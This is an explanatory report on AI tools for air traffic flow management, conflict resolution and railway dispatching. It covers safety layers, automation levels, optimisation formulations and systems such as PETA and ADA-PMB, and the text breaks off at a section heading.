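# AI traffic optimisation in aviation and public transport: assuring its safety and overseeing its decisions

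## Background: who decides what in air and public transport traffic

A traffic optimiser is software that recommends or makes choices about schedules, routes, order or speed to improve a stated measure, such as total delay. Airlines, air traffic authorities, railways and bus operators use it to draw up timetables, pick routes and decide which vehicle goes first. Vendors now sell much of this software as artificial intelligence (AI). A recent example is SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched in September 2026.

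Most AI tools for traffic optimisation do not directly control aircraft or trains. People and other equipment act on their output later, closer to the event. Whether a mistake in the output causes a late arrival or an accident depends a good deal on who those people are, what the equipment does and how much time remains. Aviation and public transport both divide traffic decisions into layers, from months before a journey to the last seconds before a possible collision.

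### The layers in aviation

Airlines first set their schedules months ahead, deciding which flights will operate, when, and with which aircraft and crews. Each airline plans largely for itself, so their combined schedules can include more flights than an airport or a stretch of airspace can handle in a given hour, especially in bad weather.

Air traffic flow management is planning, hours or days ahead, that keeps the number of flights within what airports and airspace sectors can handle. (A sector is a block of airspace that one controller or a small team looks after.) Across most of Europe, this is done by the operations centre of EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates the continent's air traffic. In *A Guide to the Network Manager Operations Centre*, EUROCONTROL describes how staff use the six days before a flight to fit capacity to the forecast demand, or demand to the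 capacity, and publish an agreed plan for the day. They adjust the plan on the day itself. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025) contains procedures for low visibility, de-icing and strikes, and an annex on the computer system that allocates departure slots, which keep flights on the ground until there is room for them further along. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, the agency's own flow management system has much the same purpose, to reduce imbalances between demand and capacity.

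Flow management protects people as well as saving time. In *Air traffic flow management (ATFM)*, Bulgaria's air navigation service provider, BULATSA, lists preventing demand from exceeding the declared capacity of sectors and airports as the first aim, and using the network's capacity as fully as possible as the second. These aims can conflict, because a tool that cuts delay by filling sectors closer to their limits uses up some of the margin that protects controllers from overload.

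Once aircraft are flying, controllers take over and work minutes ahead. They instruct pilots to change heading, height or speed to maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. In cruise airspace under radar, this is commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If separation fails, equipment on board detects the other aircraft and, less than a minute before a possible collision, instructs the crew to climb or descend.

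### The layers on railways and bus networks

A railway timetable serves the same purpose as an airline schedule and also handles some of what flow management does in aviation, because its planners usually know the whole line and can leave gaps between trains in advance. On the day, dispatchers decide in real time whether to reorder, hold, reroute or cancel trains and buses. For instance, when an express runs six minutes late, a dispatcher decides whether the stopping train ahead of it carries on or waits in a siding.

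The signalling system is the layer below the dispatcher. Its core is the interlocking, the logic that stops anyone from setting conflicting train routes at the same time. Separate equipment, called automatic train protection, brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or the limit of its permitted movement, as when a driver misses a stop signal. *Railway applications* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for metros and other urban lines, makes a related division by listing the functions of train operation separately from those of operation management and supervision.

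A bus network has a timetable and dispatchers, but no equivalent of a railway interlocking. Traffic lights help, and some buses have automatic emergency braking, but for the most part the driver has to keep the bus clear of other vehicles and is the last defence if something goes wrong.

| Task | Aviation | Railway | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the service, months ahead | Airline schedule | Timetable | Timetable |
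| Adjust it to actual demand and disruption | Flow management, days to hours ahead | Dispatching, hours to minutes ahead | Dispatching, hours to minutes ahead |
| Keep vehicles apart | Controllers, minutes ahead | Interlocking, whenever a train needs a route | Driver |
| Prevent an accident at the last moment | Collision avoidance on board | Automatic train protection | Driver |

### Where the optimisers work, and what lies beneath them

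Traffic optimisers work mostly on planning the service and adjusting it. Timetabling, flow management and dispatching suit this sort of software because they involve a very large number of possible combinations and produce results that can be scored in minutes of delay. However, in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), lists assistance to air traffic controllers and aircrew among the uses of AI already being explored, and some of that assistance would extend AI into the separation layer.

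An error in a plan is tolerable as long as the layers below do not depend on the plan being correct. For example, if a flow plan brings two aircraft to the same point at the same minute, the controller turns one of them. If dispatching software proposes the same stretch of track for two trains, the interlocking blocks the second route, regardless of why the software proposed it.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides what it calls conflict management in air traffic into three layers: strategic conflict management (roughly, the work that schedules and flow plans do in advance), separation provision and collision avoidance. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) explains a design concept for air traffic systems about 25 years ahead. It starts from the premise that any system of separation can fail.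 Because collision avoidance must act when that happens, it must not depend on the components that separation uses.

ICAO also concluded that designers may not count collision avoidance when they calculate whether separation is safe enough. Some people had argued for recovering the cost of on-board equipment by letting aircraft fly closer together. ICAO's concept rules this out, because separation has to reach its required level of safety without help from the collision avoidance layer beneath it. This argument covers only separation and collision avoidance. It does not settle whether the developer of a flow management tool may count on controllers to correct the tool's mistakes when assessing its safety, though much of the logic seems to apply there too. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, made the broader point in its response to the concept that system design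 has to respect the different nature of the layers.

That difference matters because the lower layers catch some errors much better than others. A working interlocking blocks a conflicting route no matter how often it is requested. An air traffic controller, however, has limited attention. If a flow plan sends too many aircraft into a sector, the controller has more conflicts to resolve and less time for each, so the error weakens the layer that should catch it. Interlockings keep trains apart, but they don't prevent a crowd from building up on a platform after a dispatching program cancels two trains in a row.

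### Prediction, optimisation and learning

"AI" is a loose term in this field. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) applies it to technology that works towards objectives set by people and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes machine learning, methods that reason from logic or stored knowledge, and statistical methods, among which EASA counts search and optimisation. A program that learns nothing from data can therefore still count as AI, so the label alone is of little use to a safety engineer.

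Prediction means estimating something that nobody can yet observe, such as how many aircraft will enter a sector between 14:00 and 14:20. Software can do this in several ways, for example with simple arithmetic on flight plans or with a model trained on past traffic. The estimate affects traffic only when a person or another program uses it to make a decision.

Optimisation by explicit rules searches through possible decisions for the one that scores best on a formula, within limits that engineers have written down. Suppose trains A and B are approaching a junction that they must pass at least three minutes apart. A can get there at 10:00 and B at 10:01. If A goes first, B waits until 10:03 and loses two minutes. If B goes first, A waits until 10:04 and loses four. A program that minimises train delay sends A first.

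Now suppose A carries 100 passengers and B carries 500. Sending A first delays B's passengers by 2 minutes each, or 1,000 passenger-minutes in total. Sending B first delays A's passengers by 4 minutes each, or 400 passenger-minutes, so a program that minimises passenger delay sends B first. This answer and the earlier one are each correct for the formula used. An engineer can read and dispute both the formula and the three-minute limit, but with several hundred trains nobody could check the resulting plan by eye.

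Machine learning replaces some of the written rules with parameters that an algorithm fits to data. EASA describes the most common form, supervised learning, in a 2024 concept paper. The data include the expected answers, a cost function measures how far the model's output is from them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the output more accurate. A bus operator could train a model on past trips to predict the running time to each stop from the hour, the weather and the state of the roads. Nobody writes the relation between rain and running time into the program, so it is harder to inspect than a written rule such as a three-minute limit.

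Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximise a numerical reward. A railway could have a program dispatch simulated trains for thousands of days, with a penalty for every minute of delay, until it learned a workable policy for holding and releasing trains at a busy junction. The training favours whatever earns reward in the simulator, which may include habits that succeed only because the simulator leaves something out.

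Many products sold as AI combine these methods. EASA calls mixtures of its families "hybrid AI". It reported in 2023 that learning still predominated in the applications it received from industry, but that aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods. In traffic software, a natural combination is a learned model that forecasts demand or running times and a conventional optimiser that chooses the plan. Errors in the forecast then affect the plan. If the model forecasts 38 flights for a sector and 45 arrive (invented figures again), the plan will be bad even if the optimiser worked correctly.

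### Two scales of automation

EASA grades AI systems by the role that remains for the human user. Its 2026 paper gives four levels, and the concept paper fills in the detail:

- **Level 0:** the system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** the system helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide. The person takes every decision and carries out every action.
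- **Level 2:** the system can select and carry out actions automatically. A person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- **Level 3:** the system has full authority to decide and act. In its announcement of a new draft of the concept paper, EASA (2026) describes operations in which the user is either remote or not present at all.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on who puts a decision into effect. A program that proposes a new route for a flight, which a flow manager then accepts or rejects, is at Level 1. If the program sends the route out automatically and the flow manager can only cancel it, the program is at Level 2, even if it chooses routes in the same way. The level describes the intended division of work and does not measure how carefully the flow manager reviews each proposal.

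Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA), which concern the driving of the train. ERTMS.be, in *Automatic Train Operation*, sets out grades 1 to 4 for main lines, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur, in *Future issues and challenges*, adds that engineers sometimes distinguish a grade 0:

- **GoA0:** entirely manual driving, including the choice of speed, as on a conventional tramway.
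- **GoA1:** manual driving, possibly with advice from an on-board system. Train protection guards against missed signals.
- **GoA2:** automatic driving, with a driver in the cab who can take back control.
- **GoA3:** automatic driving without a driver, but with other staff on the train who can step in when normal operation breaks down.
- **GoA4:** automatic driving with no need for staff on the train.

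The IEC assigns urban lines a grade of automation (GoA) from 1, "non-automated", to 4, "unattended". Metros have operated at GoA4 for more than 30 years, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, says only a few projects have reached GoA2 on the wider European network.

A grade of automation is a poor guide to how a railway makes its traffic decisions. Human dispatchers can run a GoA4 metro, and a tram at GoA0 can follow a timetable drawn up by an AI tool. However, automatic driving systems follow timetable information sent from the trackside, so from GoA2 upwards a dispatching program's revised timings could change how a train accelerates and brakes without a driver interpreting them. Train protection still applies, and *What is Automatic Train Operation* (Railway News, 2025) describes it as the safety enforcer that supervises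 automatic driving.

### The basic safety vocabulary

A hazard is a system state that, with other conditions, can lead to an accident. An overloaded sector, for example, harms nobody by itself, but two aircraft may come too close if a pilot also mishears an instruction. A software failure does not always create a hazard, since a dispatching program that crashes may cause only delay. A program that runs as designed can still create a hazard if its formula accounts for time but not workload.

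A safety barrier is a person, rule or device that stops an error from becoming an accident. Controllers, the minimum separation distance, interlockings and bus drivers are all barriers. So is flow management, because it protects controllers from overload. A tool that changes flow plans therefore changes a barrier, even if its vendor describes it only as a way to improve efficiency.

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use, so evidence about a tool that advises a flow manager in ordinary weather does not automatically cover the same tool in a snowstorm, or after an upgrade that lets it issue routes without approval.

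An assurance level sets how rigorous the evidence from development and testing must be, based on the harm a failure could do. EASA's concept paper uses "development assurance level" for aircraft systems and "software assurance level" for air traffic management. For urban railways, the IEC leaves the safety level of each function to a risk analysis of the particular application. Assurance levels are independent of EASA's Levels 0 to 3, despite the similar name. A Level 1 tool that forecasts sector load may need stronger evidence than a Level 2 tool that assigns parking stands, because a wrong forecast can do more harm.

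## How AI tools predict and route air traffic

Flow management software predicts the path of each flight, counts the flights expected in every sector and at every airport, compares those counts with capacity, and then proposes delays or reroutes for the flights that don't fit. Machine learning has made the most progress in prediction. The software still chooses delays largely by conventional optimisation, and AI that keeps individual aircraft apart remains at the research stage.

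According to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026), flow management delayed the average flight by 2.4 minutes in 2025. Airspace limits caused 1.7 minutes of this delay and airport limits caused 0.7. Across the year's 11.1 million flights, the delay came to about 440,000 hours.

### Predicting each flight

A trajectory prediction estimates an aircraft's position and altitude at each moment of its flight. The traditional method is based on physics. BADA, a performance model that EUROCONTROL maintains, uses figures for each aircraft type to calculate a climb or descent from the balance of energy. However, two aircraft of the same type rarely descend alike. The ground system has no data on an aircraft's exact mass, the pilot's intentions or the local wind, and procedures differ between airlines.

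A model can learn some of this variation from past flights. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider. The model uses BADA's energy equations to keep predicted paths physically plausible, but replaces BADA's standard values for airspeed, thrust and drag with values fitted to recorded flights.

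They then compared both models with actual descents by Boeing 737-800s during one week of July 2019. The average error in the rate of descent fell from 1,009 feet per minute to 566, and the average error in airspeed fell from 23 knots to 17. This is a real improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute that lasts two minutes still puts the predicted altitude off by more than the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet. A model tuned to traffic over London would also need new data for another region.

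A flight's route may be unknown days ahead because the airline has not yet filed a flight plan. A doctoral project described in Engage's *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction* modelled each airline's route choices and predicted the right route in 89.6% of cases, compared with 82.8% for PREDICT, EUROCONTROL's tool for this task.

On the day of the flight, take-off time causes most of the trouble. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions*, found that EUROCONTROL's flow system already predicts time in the air fairly well, and that most of the error in its arrival times comes from not knowing when the aircraft will leave. Their own system, PETA, combines three models built from decision trees. In a test on flights from March to June 2023, each had a smaller average error than the existing system:

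| Model | What it predicts | Existing system's error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-on | Delay caused by the aircraft's late arrival from its previous flight | 10.3 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| FADE | The final delay that flow management will impose | 15.2 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| AirborneTime | Time from take-off to landing | 5.0 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

These invented figures show how the models work together. An aircraft is due to leave at 14:00, and its previous flight will land at 13:40. Knock-on estimates that such a short turnaround will make it 25 minutes late. Flow management has also delayed the flight, and FADE estimates that delay at 15 minutes. PETA takes the larger figure, 25 minutes, then adds 10 minutes for taxiing and 90 in the air, which gives an arrival time of 16:05. It uses that time to estimate the turnaround before the aircraft's next flight, and repeats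 the process for the aircraft's later flights that day. An error in the morning can therefore make several later predictions wrong.

PETA's arrival time predictions were more accurate than the existing system's in about two-thirds of cases, by 14 minutes on average, and less accurate in the remaining third, by 7 minutes on average. The evaluation included an eight-month live trial with airlines, airports and air traffic providers. All three authors work for EUROCONTROL, so the organisation was assessing its own tool, though it checked the predictions against recorded arrival times.

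FADE has a weakness that its average results don't show. When a flight's delay is going to stay the same or grow, the existing system predicts it better than FADE does. FADE uses information about the flight and the restrictions that already apply to it, but not about restrictions elsewhere in the network that may soon affect it. It is good at forecasting that a delay will shrink, which is what usually happens, but a flow manager probably most needs a warning when the delay won't shrink.

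International Airport Review reports that London Heathrow deployed a machine-learning tool after a study led by EUROCONTROL. EUROCONTROL also supplies the network with machine-learning predictions, and its slides on *Reactionary Delay and AOP NOP integration* record that users want a common way to access them. Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, aimed to improve the count of aircraft in each sector at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht control centre by correcting flight plans to match the paths that aircraft fly, up to six hours before they enter the centre's airspace.

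### Counting flights and comparing them with capacity

Once the software has a trajectory for each flight, it lays the trajectories over a map of the sectors and counts the aircraft in each sector in each period. A flight that leaves 20 minutes late falls in a later period than predicted, so even a good count contains many small errors. These errors often cancel out, except when a common cause, such as fog at a large airport, delays a group of flights together.

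Capacity is harder to determine than the count, because it changes with how supervisors divide the airspace. Pepper and colleagues describe how supervisors combine the 32 basic sectors of London's en-route airspace into between 5 and 15 working groups, depending on traffic. Combining sectors saves staff, but it doesn't add their capacities together. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (Beiser, 2026) models a combined sector as having only the capacity of its highest-capacity member, so two sectors that can take 30 and 25 flights separately can take 30 together.

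A count of aircraft is also only a rough measure of a controller's workload. Twenty aircraft cruising in parallel may need less attention than twelve that are climbing and descending across each other's paths. The Bluebird researchers are trying to measure workload more directly with a prototype that uses a neural network to estimate how much each aircraft adds to the controller's mental load.

The US FAA plans to show traffic, weather and flow restrictions on one display in its replacement flow system, so that managers can see a mismatch alongside the measures already in force.

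### Choosing the delays

When the number of flights exceeds capacity, someone must decide which flights wait. Researchers have treated this as a mathematical problem since the 1980s. According to *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025), Amedeo Odoni was among the first to formalise it, and Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson later built on his work. Their 1998 formulation, which includes capacity limits for both airports and airspace, is the usual starting point for later models.

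Its decision variables are a set of yes-or-no values. Let w(f, j, t) equal 1 if flight f has entered sector j by period t, and 0 if it has not. Airports count as places on the route too, so the same variables record take-offs and landings. In a simplified form, the problem is:

```
minimise     Σ_f [ c_g · g(f)  +  c_a · a(f) ]

subject to   Σ_f [ w(f, j, t) − w(f, j′, t) ]    ≤  S(j, t)    for every sector j and period t
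             Σ_f [ w(f, k, t) − w(f, k, t−1) ]   ≤  A(k, t)    for every destination k and period t
```

The top line is the cost of delay. For each flight, g(f) is the delay on the ground, a(f) is the delay in the air, and c_g and c_a are their costs per minute. In the sector constraint, j′ is the sector that the flight enters after j. A flight that has entered j but not yet j′ contributes 1 to the sum, so the sum is the number of flights in sector j, and it may not exceed the sector's capacity S. The airport constraint limits the number of flights that land during period t to the arrival capacity A, and a matching constraint limits departures. Further constraints prevent a flight from crossing a sector faster than it can fly, or from leaving before its aircraft has arrived from the previous flight.

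Delaying a flight in the air costs more than delaying it at the gate, because the engines are burning fuel. The cheapest plan therefore tends to delay flights before take-off, which is why departure slots exist and why researchers study the "ground holding problem".

The 1998 model keeps each flight's route fixed and changes only its timing. Newer models can also change the route and the layout of the sectors. *ASPaeroFlow* (2026) minimises overload first, then arrival delay, then the number of open sectors, and finally the number of reroutes. Each goal takes strict priority over those below it, so a plan with one less unit of overload ranks above any plan with more overload, however much delay it adds. The program must include every flight, so it cannot clear an overload by dropping one.

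The Bertsimas and Stock Patterson model, by contrast, treats capacity as an absolute limit. If capacity drops while many flights are already in the air, there may be no plan that stays within the limit, and the solver returns none. A program that penalises overload heavily instead of forbidding it always returns a plan, but that plan may contain an overload. Users need to see any overload clearly on their screens.

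### A storm that lasts an hour too long

In this invented example, an airport can land 60 aircraft an hour, and 55 an hour are due to arrive. A storm cuts the landing rate to 40 an hour for two hours, so the queue grows by 15 aircraft an hour and reaches 30. When the storm ends, the airport has only five spare landings an hour, so the queue takes six more hours to clear. Over those eight hours the queue averages 15 aircraft, which makes 120 aircraft-hours of delay.

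If the storm lasts a third hour, the queue reaches 45 aircraft and takes nine more hours to clear. It averages 22.5 aircraft over the twelve hours, for a total delay of 270 aircraft-hours. The extra hour of bad weather more than doubles the delay because an airport that runs close to capacity recovers slowly.

Flow managers have to plan for that third hour before they know what the weather will be, because many of the flights take off well before they are due to land. Suppose the forecast shows the storm ending after two hours, so they release 60 flights to arrive in the third. If the storm continues and only 40 can land, the other 20 arrive without a landing slot. Controllers, whose job the storm has already made harder, must then put those 20 in holding patterns or send them to other airports, while keeping them apart and watching for any that are running short of fuel.

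The obvious remedy is to be cautious and release only 40 flights. The trouble is that caution is expensive if the storm does end on time:

| Flights released for the third hour | Storm ends after two hours | Storm lasts a third hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 aircraft-hours | 270 aircraft-hours, about 20 of them in the air |
| 40 | 270 aircraft-hours | 270 aircraft-hours, all on the ground |

(The figure of 20 assumes that managers cut the next hour's arrivals to 40, so that the holding aircraft can land.)

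A program that minimises total delay would always release 60 flights, since this is never worse and may be much better. Giving airborne delay more weight changes this less than one might expect. If an hour in the air counts as three on the ground, the total for releasing 60 in the bad outcome rises from 270 to 310. The average total is still lower for releasing 60 unless the chance of a third hour of storm is above 79%. At 75%, the program would send up 20 aircraft that will probably have nowhere to land.

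The arithmetic is correct, but the cost formula counts every aircraft-hour in the air equally, whereas the strain on controllers may rise steeply as more aircraft are holding. Engineers can address this by setting a separate limit, for instance that no more than ten aircraft may arrive without a slot.

Researchers build uncertainty into the plan in several ways. Two-stage stochastic programs choose a plan now and allow for corrections once the weather is known. Chance constraints require the plan to stay within a limit with a stated probability. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* combines a learned prediction with a third approach, distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that still performs acceptably if the predicted probabilities are somewhat wrong. All of these methods reduce the dependence on one forecast, but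 they don't help much if the formula gives no weight to what overloads a controller.

### Routes for a single airline

Airlines use similar methods for their own flights. An airline dispatcher, whose job differs from a railway dispatcher's, plans a flight's route and follows its progress. Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines have used Flyways AI, a tool from the company Air Space Intelligence, since 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how the tool uses data on traffic, wind and weather to predict conditions during the flight and suggest more efficient routes. The dispatcher can try out alternatives and chooses the route. This would put the tool at Level 1 on EASA's scale.

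Alaska, which operates about 1,500 flights a day, says that Flyways saves tens of thousands of hours in the air and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. No independent measurement supports these figures, and they don't fit together well. A million gallons divided by even 20,000 hours is 50 gallons an hour, while an airliner such as a Boeing 737 burns several hundred. The hours may cover several years or include time saved in other ways. The savings may well be real, but these figures are not a sound basis for a business case or a safety argument for another system.

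They also concern one airline. Delta and United now work with the same company, and the best route for each airline may not be best for the airspace as a whole. If several airlines steer around a storm through the same gap, they could fill the sector on the other side. Flow management is responsible for preventing this, and the FAA has hired Air Space Intelligence to build SMART for that work.

### AI that keeps aircraft apart

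Some learned models already work close to the separation layer, so their errors directly affect the gap between two aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* describes COAST, a service that uses an airport's weather and past flights to build models that help space out its arriving aircraft. The idea is to space them by time instead of by a fixed distance. In a strong headwind, aircraft cover the ground more slowly, so a fixed distance wastes landing slots.

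Conflict resolution software has to find a change of heading, height or speed that stops a conflict from becoming a loss of separation. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) defines a conflict as a predicted breach of the separation minimum within a chosen period ahead. A loss of separation is the breach itself. Much of the recent research uses reinforcement learning, and the design by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* is a good example.

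Their program controls one aircraft and makes a decision every 30 seconds of simulated time. It has three main parts:

- **State:** the information that the program receives. It consists of the aircraft's own position, speed, heading and level, the direction and distance of its destination, and the same kind of data about the three nearest aircraft.
- **Actions:** the program can turn 5 degrees left or right or keep its heading, speed up or slow down by 50 knots or keep its speed, and climb or descend one level or stay where it is. Together these give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible actions.
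- **Reward:** reaching the destination earns 1 point. The program loses 0.5 for each step in which another aircraft at the same level is closer than 10 kilometres, and 1 if the distance falls below 0.2 kilometres, which counts as a near mid-air collision. It also loses points for distance from the destination, for leaving the sector and for each step that passes.

Training starts with three other aircraft and a separation limit of 4.5 kilometres. Each time the program succeeds in 90 of the last 100 flights, the simulator adds traffic and raises the limit, up to 36 aircraft and 10 kilometres.

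The method is new because it keeps several options open. Earlier programs tended to settle on one kind of manoeuvre, such as a right turn, and got stuck if something blocked it. Li and colleagues use a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for each of the 27 actions, so a right turn and a climb can both score highly.

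In the densest simulated traffic, the program succeeded 94.1% of the time and had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next best method. That is good for this line of research, but about one run in 17 still failed, although the researchers had designed the traffic to produce as many conflicts as possible.

Sector capacity was a limit in the flow problem, but here a loss of separation only incurs a penalty. The program loses 0.5 for one step within 10 kilometres of another aircraft and gains 1 for arriving, so a brief breach can score better than a detour that would lose more than 0.5 in other penalties. The researchers deliberately softened the separation rule so that the program could explore during training. They kept some firm limits by removing actions the aircraft could not perform from the program's options, but no equally firm limit prevents it from choosing an action that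 leads to a loss of separation.

The simulator is also much simpler than real airspace. The other aircraft fly straight at a constant 800 kilometres an hour and never react, and each action has an exactly predictable result. Pepper and colleagues warn that a program trained on such noise-free paths can perform poorly in real traffic. Their own simulator varies climb rates and speeds, hides the true wind from the program and can delay a pilot's response. Reinforcement learning needs many thousands of hours of practice. The simulator can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 10,000 hours take a little over eight days.

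Other studies from 2026 cover lighter aircraft at low altitude and give the program a simpler choice of actions. The work on structured and unstructured airspaces covers urban air mobility, such as air taxis, and lets the program only reduce, hold or increase speed. If that fails, collision avoidance equipment on board takes over. Under the ICAO principle that separation must be safe enough without collision avoidance, designers could not rely on this equipment to make up for a weak program. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) also relies on speed changes, for small drones, and penalises undesirable speeds because abrupt changes can destabilise a drone carrying a payload. It assumes that all aircraft openly share their position and movement. These results provide little evidence about airliners, which can manoeuvre in more ways and carry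 far more people.

### How far conflict resolution is from operational use

Project Bluebird probably gives the best public indication, because its researchers have put AI agents through exams modelled on those for trainee controllers. The agents failed the first round, in January 2025. According to a project account published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers, the cause was a lack of processing power, not the agent's method. By August 2025, the better of the published results, from an agent that follows written rules, was satisfactory in three of four areas, close to a pass. The two rounds covered only rules-based and optimisation agents, so they are not evidence about reinforcement learning, although the project has also developed agents of that kind.

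A pass would correspond to an early stage of a controller's training, in an artificial sector. The next step is shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data and its output is recorded but not used. Aerospace America reported plans for an experiment in 2026 that would feed an agent real-time traffic data. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed a live shadow trial of one sector among the project's aims.

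Pepper and colleagues call certified operational use "a significant long-term challenge". They expect earlier benefits outside live control, where an agent that handles routine traffic roughly like a controller could help test new airspace designs or train staff.

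## How AI tools schedule and dispatch trains and buses

Trains can't steer around each other, so most railway traffic decisions are about which train goes first on each shared piece of track. In Germany, software already recommends that order to some dispatchers. Programs that dispatch trains without a human still work mainly in simulators. Bus software has to keep the gaps between buses even, get them through traffic lights and, where there is no fixed route, choose whom to pick up next.

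### Timetables and their spare minutes

A timetable gives each train a path, meaning a route and a time at every station and junction along it. Two trains on the same track must be separated by at least the minimum headway, the shortest interval that the signalling allows between them. Planners usually add a buffer to this headway, which reduces the number of trains the line can carry.

Suppose the minimum headway is three minutes and trains run three minutes apart, so the line carries 20 an hour. If one train is three minutes late, every train behind it is also three minutes late until there is a gap in the timetable. If trains run four minutes apart, the first train behind the late one is two minutes late, the second is one minute late, and the third is on time, but the line carries only 15 trains an hour.

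German law pushes planners towards a fuller timetable because the company that runs the tracks must grant every request for a train path as far as it can. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German group on rail reliability, proposed binding buffers, for example of one minute, on selected approaches to busy hubs from 2027. It also proposed letting operators publish a departure time slightly earlier than the one they work to, so that boarding finishes in time.

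A timetable optimiser will remove the spare minutes that absorb delays if its formula counts only planned journey times and the number of trains. The formula must also assign a value to these minutes for the optimiser to keep them.

Some researchers want to train a model to write the timetable itself. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's programme for digital railway technology, is still researching this approach. Its paper *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) describes a model trained through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated decision-makers learn together, to generate detailed schedules.

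### Which train goes first

When trains run late, the dispatcher has to reschedule them. Suppose train A, carrying 600 passengers, was due at a junction at 10:00 but can't reach it before 10:04. Train B, carrying 200, is due there at 10:03. Trains must pass the junction at least three minutes apart.

| Order | Train A passes | Train B passes | Train delay | Passenger delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
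| B first | 10:06, 6 minutes late | 10:03, on time | 6 train-minutes | 3,600 passenger-minutes |
| A first | 10:04, 4 minutes late | 10:07, 4 minutes late | 8 train-minutes | 3,200 passenger-minutes |

As in the earlier junction example, the better order depends on whether the program counts trains or passengers. Computation can't settle that choice because it is a policy decision.

The order that minimises passenger delay is also sensitive to small changes in A's arrival time. If A arrives at 10:05 instead of 10:04, sending it first makes both trains five minutes late, a total delay of 4,000 passenger-minutes. Sending B first still causes 3,600 passenger-minutes of delay, because A would have to wait until 10:06 whether it arrived at 10:04 or 10:05. Sending B first therefore becomes the better choice once A arrives more than half a minute after 10:04.

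Engineers write the choice as a yes-or-no variable. Let t_A and t_B be the times at which the trains enter the shared track, h the headway, and y a variable that equals 1 if A goes first and 0 if B does:

```
t_B  ≥  t_A + h − M · (1 − y)
t_A  ≥  t_B + h − M · y
```

M is a very large number. When y is 1, the first line makes B wait for A, and M makes the second line so easy to satisfy that it has no effect. When y is 0, the second line makes A wait for B, and the first has no effect. Further constraints stop a train from running faster than it can or leaving a station before its published time.

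Each pair of trains needs a variable like this at every piece of track they share. Ten trains at one junction make 45 pairs and more than 3.6 million possible orders. The choices also affect each other, since a train that waits at one junction arrives late at the next. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AI traffic management of the future* defines the goal as minimising total delay across all trains and stops, and notes that the time to find the best answer typically grows exponentially with the number of trains.

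A quicker method resolves conflicts two trains at a time, starting with the earliest or the most serious, but each solution can cause another conflict further down the line. Richta (2023), in *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*, argues for considering all the trains in an area together, as Deutsche Bahn's main dispatching assistant does.

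### Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that manages the tracks, developed ADA-PMB to advise its dispatchers. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how the program takes a snapshot of the trains, the timetable, the routes already set and any closed track. The program then lists the routes and speed profiles available to each train, and a commercial solver looks for the combination with the least delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account.

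The solver has 60 seconds to find a plan. It may not find the best one in that time, but it can calculate a limit that no plan could beat. If its plan has 100 minutes of delay and the limit is 90, a better plan could reduce the delay by at most 10%. ADA-PMB discards any result whose gap from the limit is larger than 10%.

A train travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres while the solver runs, so the program compares the plan with the current situation before it displays any advice. It might advise letting one train overtake another or moving a train to a different track, and it shows how much time is left to act.

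Machine learning has only a supporting role. It predicts speed profiles as hints about where the solver should search first, and the solver can ignore them. Richta (2025), in slides for a railway technology colloquium, reports that these hints improve performance by up to about 10%. Her team also tried predicting whether two trains should swap places, but this brought no significant improvement and they left it out.

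One reason for this design is that DB InfraGO must by law treat competing train companies equally. Zieger and Richta considered machine learning unsuitable for the core because its choices are hard to explain and hard to prove optimal. According to Richta (2025), in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, an explicit formula meant that DB InfraGO could show the Federal Network Agency, Germany's rail regulator, how the program makes its choices. Such a formula can still favour some train companies, but the regulator can see which ones.

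Computing time also limits the area the program can cover. Each instance usually plans about 20 minutes ahead for one part of the network and passes its results to the next area along a train's route. The next area sends no results back, so the overall plan may not be the best one for the network, even if each area's plan is good.

#### From advice to action

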